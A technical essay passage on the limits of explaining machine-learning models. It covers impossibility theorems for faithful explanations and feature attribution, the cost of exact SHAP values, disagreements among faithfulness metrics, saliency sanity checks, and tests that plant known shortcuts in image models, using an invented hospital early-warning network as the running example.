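(the model's surprise at the right output) + (length of a fully faithful explanation) ≥ (complexity of the right output, given the input)

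Surprise here is the number of bits needed to identify the right output using the model's probabilities, and more likely outputs need fewer bits. The explanation lets a reader recover those probabilities, so the explanation and those bits together form a program that produces the right output. Their combined length can't be less than the output's complexity, which is the length of the shortest such program. If the complexity is 1,000 bits and the model gives the output a probability of 2^-200, the surprise is 200 bits and the explanation needs at least roughly 800. A model that does well on a complex task therefore can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

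The result matters for long outputs such as text and images, but it is uninformative for a yes-or-no output, which has only about one bit of complexity. In Suzuki and Wang's sense, "the model gives this patient a 70% chance of a flag" is a completely faithful explanation of that output, although it contains no reason. They also acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate how complex a real task is, so any claim about that complexity remains a hypothesis.

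Both proofs tie interpretability to length. Rao counts any short enough program as interpretable. This is doubtful, because a short program can scramble its input in ways nobody can follow. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an explanation must be short to be interpretable. That is more reasonable, but people use long documents without reading them in full. Similarly, a balanced decision tree with 1,024 endpoints is too long to memorise, but a nurse needs to answer only ten questions to explain one output.

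Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to assume that explanations will remain "unfaithful", but their proof supports only the claim that explanations will remain incomplete. An explanation can leave out most of the process without saying anything false, as NIST's tornado warning does.

### What attribution scores can't tell a user

Feature attributions don't try to imitate the whole model, so the gap theorem is no threat to them. They have impossibility theorems of their own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

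- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a reference set.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

SHAP, the standard method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along the path from a reference input to the actual input.

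Users often use such scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. A hypothetical example shows why this can fail. Two models predict risk from heart rate alone, and the reference set contains two patients with heart rates of 60 and 140.

| Heart rate | 60 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from model A | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Risk from model B | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

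Both models predict a risk of 0.60 for a patient with a heart rate of 100, and both average 0.40 over the reference set. Completeness therefore requires a heart rate score of +0.20 in each. But a slightly lower heart rate reduces the predicted risk in model A and increases it in model B, and a reader cannot tell the direction of the change from the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two behaviours near the case of interest. Whatever rule a user applies to infer the behaviour from the score, its true positive rate and true negative rate add up to at most 1 in the worst case, no better than a coin toss. The theorem requires that the reference set include cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the range of possible models be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary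 size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the input raises the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The scores alone could not justify this conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was wrong.

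The theorem concerns the worst possible models, which training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation. For one family of simple curves, they prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the models. In their experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to chance in most cases. The plain gradient, however, is reliable for small enough changes.

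They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a heart rate of 95 would lower the risk, one can change the number in a copy of the record and run the model again. For a suspected watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to vary together.

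*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-verified proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs nearly duplicate each other. Suppose a record contains two blood pressure readings that almost always match. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking would then differ between the models, so using the same ranking for both would misdescribe one of them. Ranking the readings as tied avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete. Stability here means that rankings agree across retrained models, so anyone claiming stability should specify whether the inputs or the model may change.

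### What a user can rule out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study a wider range of methods. They consider a user who knows what kind of model is in use, for example a decision tree of unknown depth, and sees one output with its explanation. They call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the output alone leaves possible.

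If a tree can be arbitrarily deep, it can give any outputs on any finite set of other cases and still produce the same SHAP scores. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't change this. But if the user knows that the tree has, say, at most six levels, the scores become informative, because a shallow tree has few endpoints. Gradients similarly become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast they can change. A team can therefore make an explanation more useful by publishing a limit on the model's complexity with it, provided the limit is true.

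Two kinds of explanation are informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth. One is a rule without exceptions, such as "the model flags everyone who takes more than 25 breaths a minute and has falling blood pressure". The other is the *smallest* change that would alter the output, which also tells the user that no smaller change would. A rule that holds only 95% of the time isn't guaranteed to be informative, and neither is a change that is small but not the smallest. Most software for finding such changes searches for a small one without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

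Günther and colleagues set a very strict standard, counting a pattern as ruled out only if it is impossible. By that standard, a surrogate's agreement with its model on 59 randomly chosen patients is also uninformative, because the model could do anything for the remaining patients. Such agreement is still good statistical evidence that disagreement is rare, but they leave probabilistic conclusions to future work. Their theorems are a strong reason not to rely on an untested explanation of a complex model, but a much weaker objection to one tested on a random sample.

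### The cost of exact Shapley values

Software usually approximates Shapley values because computing one exactly means averaging an input's contribution over every possible group of the other inputs. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, when the inputs are statistically independent, exact SHAP scores are as hard to compute as the model's average output. The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and for neural networks with the S-shaped sigmoid function, computing it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Nobody knows an efficient way to count them, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

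Exact SHAP scores are harder to compute for realistic data. They can be intractable even for linear regression when inputs depend on one another, and they are #P-hard in general when the software takes its probabilities directly from a dataset. However, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the difficulty depends heavily on the version of SHAP. Earlier hardness results mostly concern conditional SHAP, which fills in missing inputs with values typical of similar cases, but common tools usually compute interventional SHAP, which fills them in from the reference set regardless of similarity.

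These results describe how computation grows with model size, so they don't rule out exact explanations of a small model. PREDICT, the heart disease model with 12 predictors, has only 4,096 groups of inputs to consider. Good approximations are also possible for larger models. Interventional scores have a simple error guarantee, although *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, from the same newsletter as the article on the trilemma, takes the hardness results to mean that such guarantees are difficult to obtain. A score can be estimated by averaging random draws. Each draw puts the inputs in a random order, picks a random reference patient, and switches that patient's values one at a time to those of the patient being explained, recording how much the output changes when the input of interest switches. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average of about 3,000 draws is within 0.05 of the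 exact score with 95% confidence, however many inputs there are.

A team that reports SHAP scores should therefore state the version, the reference set and the approximation error. It shouldn't expect more precise scores to solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues found, since the scores in the heart rate example were exact.

### Replies to the impossibility results

An explanation has worst-case faithfulness if it matches the model on every possible input, and operational faithfulness if it matches the model on the operational distribution. The gap theorem rules out only worst-case faithfulness for an explanation simpler than the model. *The Explainability Trilemma* gives the example of a model for retinal scans whose strangest behaviour appears only for combinations of measurements that no eye could produce, so a simple explanation could still be right about every real patient.

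Suppose a model follows a short rule for everyone under 130 and gives random answers for anyone older. The whole model may be extremely complex, but the short rule makes no errors on living patients. This example disproves Rao's lemma that a simpler explanation must have some average error even when the distribution covers only part of the input space. One of Rao's later theorems is more helpful. If the output changes gradually and the data lie on a 10-dimensional surface within a 1,000-dimensional space, the size of a sufficient explanation grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

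Testing has to establish whether the disagreements fall outside ordinary use, and often they won't. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* describes a model in which two biomarkers interact with a patient's age. LIME fits a straight-line surrogate around one patient, misses the interaction and still produces a tidy chart of the two biomarkers. Patients of the relevant age are not unusual. Conditions also change. A hospital may admit different patients or replace its sensors, and an attacker may look for inputs where the explanation fails.

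The other reply is that an explanation need not imitate the model. It can be a statement such as "This patient would not have been flagged with a breathing rate of 20 and the same values for everything else", and a single run of the model can show whether it is true. No theorem about complexity rules out such a statement, because it covers only two inputs. Rao's definition doesn't count it as an explanation, although Rao recommends requirements tailored to a purpose, each with its own range of inputs and tolerable error.

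I find this reply convincing as far as the logic goes, but it moves part of the problem to the reader.

A nurse who learns that a breathing rate of 20 would have cancelled the flag may assume that 19 would too, or that the same holds for the next patient. Günther and colleagues point out that people routinely draw such conclusions, which may be wrong for a complex model.

### Wording a claim within these limits

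"The explanations accurately reflect the model" is too broad to survive these results. Suppose the invented hospital shows its nurses a surrogate tree in place of its neural network, along with one change that would cancel each flag. It could claim this instead:

> For adult inpatients at this hospital, with the current monitors and network, the tree gives the same answer as the network for at least 95% of flagged patients and at least 95% of the others. For at least 95% of flags, making only the stated change would cancel the flag.

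The claim has a bounded error and a named distribution, and a random sample can refute either of its sentences. The second sentence is needed because a surrogate can agree with the network for the wrong reasons, as the bank's surrogate did.

Monitoring is unusually easy here because the hospital can run the tree and the network on every record, and rerun the network on a copy of the record with the stated change, before a nurse sees anything. If either check fails, the screen can show a notice that no reliable explanation is available. The tree still differs from the network somewhere, as the gap theorem requires, but the nurse doesn't see an explanation that failed a check. The hospital then needs a limit on how often explanations may be missing, or it could meet the claim by withholding most of them.

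The team should also decide in advance what happens when conditions change. After a switch to new monitors, a new group of patients or a network update, the claim would no longer cover the system until someone repeats the test. A rise in failed checks would justify suspending the explanations even if nobody knows the cause. *The Explainability Trilemma* also recommends recording the explanation's role in the decision, since a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor can tolerate less error than an engineer looking for leads after an incident.

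The claim also needs a separate limit for any group whose records differ substantially from the rest. If 2% of the hospital's patients are pregnant, the tree's output could differ from the network's for all of them and still match it for 98% of patients.

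## Computed tests of faithfulness and stability

A program can test some claims about explanations without a human judge. For example, it can check whether the change stated on the invented hospital's screen would cancel a flag. Because the team also doesn't need to know the network's true reasons, it can test thousands of cases with little effort. But many different tests are called faithfulness tests, and the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

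### Three formulas

In the formulas below, x is the input and s(x) is the model's score for the output it gave, such as the probability that led the hospital's network to flag a patient. Each test alters x and measures how the score changes.

- **Sufficiency** is s(x) − s(x with only the named features kept). If the named features were enough for the output, the score hardly falls, so a low value is good.
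- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) − s(x without the named features). If the output depended on them, the score falls a long way, so a high value is good.
- **Infidelity** is the average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]² over many changes I. Here φ is the list of attribution scores, and φ·I is the fall in the model's score that they predict when the test subtracts I from the input. A low value is good.

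Suppose the network gives a patient a score of 0.90, and the screen lists fast breathing and falling blood pressure. The program first keeps those two readings and sets all the others to normal. The score drops to 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. The program then restores the record and sets only the two listed readings to normal. The score drops to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60.

Computing infidelity requires an explanation that gives numerical attributions rather than a list of reasons. If the attribution for breathing rate is 0.02 per breath a minute and the program lowers the rate by 8 breaths a minute, the score should fall by 0.16. If it actually falls by 0.20, the squared error is 0.0016. The program repeats this for many changes, often to several readings at once, and the infidelity is the average of the squared errors.

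None of these formulas includes a passing score. A list that names every feature gets a perfect sufficiency score because the test has no features left to remove, so a team should set a maximum list length in advance.

### One reason named out of two

Take a much simpler model that looks only for fast breathing and falling blood pressure. A patient has both signs, the model gives a score of 1, and the screen names fast breathing as the reason. Whether that explanation passes depends on how the model combines the signs:

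| | Either sign is enough | Both signs are required |
|---|---|---|
| Score with fast breathing alone | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 0 (pass) | 1 (fail) |
| Score with falling blood pressure alone | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0 (fail) | 1 (pass) |

All four verdicts are correct. If either sign is enough to raise the flag, fast breathing alone would have raised it, but slowing the patient's breathing would not cancel it. If the flag requires both signs, slowing the breathing would cancel it, but fast breathing alone would not have raised it.

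If the screen names both signs, it passes both tests under either rule. A nurse then can't learn from the tests whether correcting one sign would cancel the flag, which may be what she most wants to know.

Infidelity has a different weakness: the changes chosen for the test determine whether a perfect result is possible. Suppose the test removes one sign at a time from the model where either is enough. Neither removal changes the score, so attributions of zero for both signs get a perfect result, although the flag depends entirely on those signs. If the test also removes both together, the score falls by 1, and no pair of attributions can get a perfect result, because each would have to be 0 while their sum was 1.

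### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures are "rank-non-equivalent", meaning that for some model and some input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model that scores 20 when its four yes-or-no inputs are all on. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, it treats the two inputs with the highest attributions as the named reasons.

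| Attributions for the four inputs | Named inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The top row has zero infidelity because the test switches off one input at a time, and the row's values of 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the resulting drops in the model's score. But with only inputs 1 and 2 switched on, the model keeps just 1 of its 20 points. The model isn't especially strange, since switching an input on never lowers its score.

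The value 19 appears twice because removing inputs 3 and 4 leaves inputs 1 and 2, so the comprehensiveness of one pair is the sufficiency of the other. In general, a list of reasons scores well on comprehensiveness exactly when the features it leaves out would score badly on sufficiency.

The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. Older evidence suggests they are common in practice. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with each other, and that the method that scored best on one measure was often the worst on another.

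Shanklin and colleagues locate the disagreement in three choices:

1. **Comparisons:** which altered inputs does the test use?
2. **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour? It could be a fall in the score, no fall, or a fall of the predicted size.
3. **Aggregation:** how does the test combine the results into one number?

They rewrite eight published measures in these terms without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some differ in only one choice. For example, one measure rewards a fall in the score, as comprehensiveness does, but removes larger and larger sets of features and averages the falls. Aggregation can matter as much. If a set of attributions predicts every change perfectly, doubling them all leaves the correlation between predicted and actual changes at 1 but makes infidelity worse.

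Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified, meaning that the general idea leaves open some details that people have to decide for each use. They think the eight measures differ neither because they reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, like the rival ideas people hold of fairness, nor because they measure the same thing with different errors. All eight score an explanation by the model's outputs, which suggests a shared idea. The rewritten versions reproduce the originals exactly, so the differences are in what each one measures and not in how well it does so.

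One argument is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. "Fast breathing" is not yet a definite claim, because it could mean either that fast breathing was enough to trigger the flag or that there would have been no flag without it.

The case against rival ideas is weaker, because the framework admits only measures that compare the outputs of a fixed model. It therefore excludes from the start the rival idea that a faithful explanation must describe the calculations inside the model. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied. Ordinary measurement error also remains, since a program that tries too few changes will estimate infidelity badly. But neither point affects the argument about definite claims, because a more precise measurement won't help two teams who disagree about what an explanation claims.

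### What "the explanations are faithful" leaves open

If a team claims only that "the explanations are faithful" in an assurance case, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because the team can answer a bad sufficiency result with a good comprehensiveness result. With eight measures and four ways of removing features, the team could have up to 32 results to choose from.

The claim in the previous section avoids this. The comparison is a copy of the record with the stated change, and the assessment is whether the flag disappears. The aggregation is the share of flags that disappear, which must be at least 95%. An engineer who wants to know whether the network relies on a shortcut would need a different claim, perhaps that the network still flags a record when everything except the ward name is set to normal. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other, even though both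 are about faithfulness.

An average fall of 0.30 could mean that every explanation identified something fairly important, or that half produced a fall of 0.60 and the rest produced none. The share of flags that pass is more informative here because every unfaithful explanation concerns a patient.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend justifying these choices by what the explanation is for, the rules that govern it and the purposes of those rules, and they try this on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) turns similar choices into pass-or-fail relations. One requires that altering the feature with the highest attribution moves the prediction more than altering the feature with the lowest by the same amount. A test can refute that, but the requirement is weak, since an explanation of 12 features could pass with the other ten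 in completely the wrong order. A second relation requires that altering features with near-zero attributions does not meaningfully change the prediction or the explanation. This is useful because it can catch reasons that the explanation missed.

### Removing a feature creates an unnatural input

If a network requires a blood pressure reading, a program can only remove the reading by replacing it with another value, and the result depends on that value. In the first section's model, 2a + 5b, replacing each input with zero gave a score of 8 for a and 5 for b, so a seemed more important. If the program instead adds the same small amount of noise to each input, the noise in b changes the output more. Both rankings are right, because the first measures how much each input contributes compared with zero, while the second measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input.

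Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for any linear model, the best-scoring attribution method can change with the values used to replace inputs. They also ranked more than 15 methods on a large image classifier with the deletion test, which replaces pixels in order of importance and rates a method higher the faster the classifier's score falls. The ranking depended heavily on whether they replaced the pixels with a single colour, noise, shuffled pixels or something else, so a developer could pick the replacement that favours its own method.

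The altered inputs can also be unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, no living patient has a blood pressure of zero, and even a normal blood pressure is odd in a record that shows every other sign of severe blood loss. If the model's score falls after such a change, it may fall because the record is unusual rather than because the reading was important, and a poor explanation will look comprehensive. A good explanation can also look poor, because the model may give an unusual record a high score.

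Picard and colleagues found that the choice of replacement changed rankings much less in the insertion test, which starts with a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. This stability is particularly misleading because 80% of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to natural ones. The researchers explain that insertion favours whichever explanation gets the model back to familiar images in the fewest steps. The classifier also confidently recognised some object in most of the fully replaced images, so the starting image wasn't neutral.

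None of the common replacements both removed the information and kept the image natural. Picard and colleagues designed a replacement for each model by searching for an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but they don't claim it eliminates the problem.

Some tests for language models remove more or less of each word according to its attribution score, so they keep more of the text for a method that gives most words high scores than for one that gives most words low scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this can penalise a method unfairly, and it adjusts the comparison for the amount of information each method is expected to lose.

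*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) sensibly treats all such scores as complementary evidence. The hospital can make its scores more trustworthy by taking replacement readings from real patients who are otherwise similar, and by choosing two or three replacement rules before it sees any results. If the verdict depends on the rule, the claim should name the rule used.

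### Randomising the model's weights

A more basic check is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should look different from those of the trained network.

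Plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly did. Its pictures resembled those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a classifier. Such an outline can look convincing because most people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's edges. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had only memorised those labels.

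Later work has kept the idea behind the check but revised many of its results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise scores close to the best possible result under the usual measure of similarity, because two random pictures have nothing in common. The check therefore favours noisy methods, and plain gradients are often noisy. They also showed that randomising the later layers leaves part of the model intact. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, later layers can't either, so a faithful explanation should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation.

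A conflict between two tests prompted this work. Guided Backprop did worse than the gradient methods on the randomisation test, but clearly better on a test that covers parts of the image with a blurred copy and measures the effect on the output. This conflict alone doesn't show which test is at fault, since covering parts of an image has its own problems. The proof about noise is the stronger reason not to rank methods by the randomisation test.

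The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used specially built tasks in which only one of several objects determined the label, and there Guided Backprop passed. Two recent papers show how much depends on the measure of similarity:

- In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps had a similarity of 0.963 out of 1 before and after randomisation. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10.
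- In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), two measures put a method's maps at 0.99 or higher after the researchers randomised three layers, while a third gave about 0.45 to 0.56.

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two fixes for the check. One averages over many samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the similarity comparison with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomisation. They report that both made the check more reliable.

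Researchers still use the check, but with more modest aims. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to a weather model and describes passing as necessary for trustworthy attributions but not as proof that they are valid. For the hospital, a failure would be more informative than a pass. If the screen gives the same reasons after someone randomises the whole network, they come from the patient's record and not from anything the network learned. Passing shows only that the reasons depend on the network somehow, and a list chosen at random would pass too.

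### Changing the inputs but not the outputs

Another check makes a change that shouldn't affect the explanation. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every input of a network that classifies handwritten digits, then adjusted the network to cancel it. If a neuron calculates w·x + b, adding m to x and subtracting w·m from b leaves the result unchanged. The two networks therefore give the same output for every image, so it seems reasonable to require the same explanation.

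Plain gradients and Guided Backprop gave the same explanation, but multiplying the gradient by the input did not. For example, if a model adds 0.02 to a patient's risk score for every degree of temperature, the gradient multiplied by the input is 0.76 at 38°C. If the same temperature is entered in kelvin, as 311.15, and the model's constant term changes to keep the prediction the same, the attribution becomes 6.22. Temperature then looks about eight times as important, for the same patient and the same prediction.

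Integrated Gradients passed when its reference input was a black image recalculated after the shift, but failed when the reference stayed at zero. Kindermans and colleagues then added a chequered pattern to the images, and the method failed with every reference they tried, because none included the pattern. These failures are better evidence of a badly chosen reference than of a faulty method. If the reference moves with the data, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the attribution.

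The same problem affects the faithfulness tests. Zero degrees Celsius is a very different temperature from zero kelvin, so a comprehensiveness score computed by setting a temperature to zero can change with the units even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Picard and colleagues' later finding about replacements concerns a broader form of this dependence. A team can check for it by converting the records to other units, adjusting the model to match, and repeating the explanation and its test.

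### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of removing information from the effect of making the images look unusual. Their procedure, called remove and retrain, replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. They did this five times for each setting and compared each method with choosing pixels at random.

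The original network was 76.68% accurate. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them. The original network may really have depended on pixels that the new one learned to do without, so the difference in accuracy was not necessarily all an artefact.

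By this test, the basic methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, were no better than random. Some methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) partly confirmed this on a smaller dataset. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or a version of SHAP ranked highest did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. But the paper also found that smoothing alone improved the results of one method's maps. With a smooth map, the test removes whole patches, which leaves fewer neighbouring pixels from which the model can infer the missing ones, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean the map is more faithful.

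A larger problem is that the test evaluates a new model. In the earlier example of two nearly identical blood pressure readings, if the deployed network uses only the first, removing that reading and retraining would barely reduce accuracy, because the new network would use the second. An explanation that correctly named the first reading would then look wrong. Hooker and colleagues recognised this limit and removed features at several levels to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that retraining reveals which features matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones mattered to a particular prediction. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points to similar evidence that accuracy after retraining tracks how much information about the label remains in the data.

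Remove and retrain can therefore help a team compare explanation methods during development, but it is poor evidence for a claim about the explanation of why the network now in use flagged a particular patient.

### The direction of attention

Many language and image models contain attention weights, which determine how much each word or image region contributes to the next step of the calculation. These weights are never negative, so they can't separate a word that supports the output from one that counts against it, although people often treat a high weight as a reason for the output. For example, when a model predicts that a review is negative, both praise for the service and a complaint about "horrible garbage" can get high weights.

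Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check the direction by removing the word or region with the largest weight. If the explanation implies support but the model becomes *more* confident after the removal, they count a violation. They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets and averaged over three ways of removing a word. This table gives the share of violations for three of the datasets:

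| Explanation | Topics of news articles | Restaurant and shop reviews | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 28% | 31% | 40% |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 3% | 2% | 6% |

The gradient can be negative, so it supplies the missing direction. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only the sign of the gradient, which reduced violations to between 16% and 27%. Other measures mostly failed to detect the problem. Raw attention often scored well on sufficiency even where about 40% of its top features pointed the wrong way, partly because sufficiency tests many features together, which can easily hide a bad one.

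The violations are evidence against the claim that the highlighted words support the output, but not against the weaker claim that those words affected it, because a word that lowers the model's confidence also has an effect. As in the other removal tests, unnatural inputs may have caused some of the violations, although using three kinds of removal makes this less likely.

These results come from models that are small and old by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to today's chatbots. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common as they added layers, which is a reason to repeat the test on newer models. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge from the literature that attention fails all three of their standards: falsifiability, reproducibility and the ability to predict. They did not repeat the experiment.

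### Stability as evidence of faithfulness

A stable explanation changes little when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Lee and colleagues argue that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. In a heading, they write that robust and reproducible explanations "yield faithfulness", but in the text beneath it they consider what would follow if robust interpretations are generally faithful.

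A stable explanation can still be false. Suppose the hospital's screen shows "fast breathing" as the reason for every flag. This explanation is perfectly stable because it never changes with measurement noise, new units, a different ward or a different network, but it is false for every patient whose breathing had nothing to do with the flag.

A team would soon notice if a screen always gave the same reason, but would be less likely to notice if it always listed the patient's three most abnormal readings. That list would differ between patients, stay the same under small changes and make sense to a doctor, even though it was produced without using the network. The edge detector is the equivalent for images.

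Lee and colleagues could reply that they mean something stronger by robustness. They describe a translation model with a neuron that is active when the model chooses a masculine word for a doctor. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for either "doctor" or "male". They want an interpretation that still holds for sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. The screen that always blames fast breathing would fail this requirement, because its explanation stays the same even when it is no longer correct. But checking that an explanation stays correct under new conditions is already a test of faithfulness, so robustness in this sense can't be independent evidence of faithfulness. Lee and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe reproducibility as necessary but not sufficient, and point out that both interpretations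 of the neuron satisfy it until a new kind of sentence distinguishes them.

The strength of stability as evidence of faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful explanations are stable too. Suppose 95% of a team's faithful explanations and 80% of its unfaithful ones would pass a stability test. If the team starts with a 50% chance that an explanation is faithful, a pass raises that chance only to about 54%. A failure is more informative and lowers it to 20%.

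An explanation can fail a stability test and still be faithful, because a faithful explanation should sometimes change abruptly. If the network flags patients who take more than 25 breaths a minute, one extra breath can change both the output and the reason for it. Two different explanations can also both be true. If the network flags a patient only when both signs are present, "fast breathing" and "falling blood pressure" are each correct, because the absence of either would cancel the flag. But if the tool runs twice on the same record and ranks a different reading as the most important each time, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

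The hospital could make a stability test more informative by adding cases in which the explanation should change. It would first alter the readings by no more than the monitors' measurement error and keep the cases where the same correction still cancels the flag. The stated correction should stay the same in those cases. The hospital would then find pairs of similar patients who need different corrections to cancel their flags, and the stated correction should differ within each pair. The screen that always names fast breathing passes the first part of the test but fails the second.

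## Experiments in which the true reason for an output is known

When an explanation gets a bad faithfulness score, researchers can't be sure whether the explanation or the test is at fault, because nobody knows the true reason for the model's output. They can remove much of this doubt by planting a cause themselves, confirming that it changes the output, and then checking whether the explanation includes it.

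The invented hospital could do this with a copy of its training data. Its engineers would set the bed code to an unused number, such as 99, for every patient who later needed intensive care, and train a second network on those records. That network would probably learn the shortcut, but the engineers should check by entering 99 in the records of patients it doesn't flag. If it then flags most of them, the bed code is a true reason for those flags, and an explanation that lists only breathing and blood pressure is wrong. The engineers also need a network trained without the shortcut, because otherwise a method that names the bed code for every network would look perfect.

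This is stronger evidence than a computed score because the right answer doesn't depend on the explanation or on a choice between formulas. It also partly avoids the problem of unnatural inputs, since code 99 appeared many times in the second network's training. But the test only measures how well the method finds a planted cause in a network that no nurse uses. Planted causes tend to be strong and simple, while the real network may depend on a faint pattern across twenty readings. A failure is therefore better evidence of how the method would perform on the real network than a success is, because a method that can't find bed code 99 is unlikely to find the faint pattern, but one that finds the code may still miss it.

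### Image models with a planted shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in models that classify hand X-rays by bone age, knee X-rays by arthritis and photographs of dogs by breed. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Their other shortcuts were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

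To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how many it reassigned to the class associated with that shortcut. They called a model reliant if it reassigned more than 85% of the images. They compared these models with normal ones, which reassigned fewer than 10% with any of the shortcuts.

They then tested four feature attribution methods on images with the tag. For a model that relies on the tag, an ideal map would highlight only the tag, so they scored each map's similarity to that ideal, with 1 meaning identical. They did the same for normal models, whose maps should look nothing like the ideal.

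| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, reliant model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods found the tag in the reliant models, and Guided Backprop did best, although it had done poorly on the randomisation check. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the reliant model's score was never more than 0.07 above the normal model's, and for plain gradients it was lower. A bright tag on one of these maps is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

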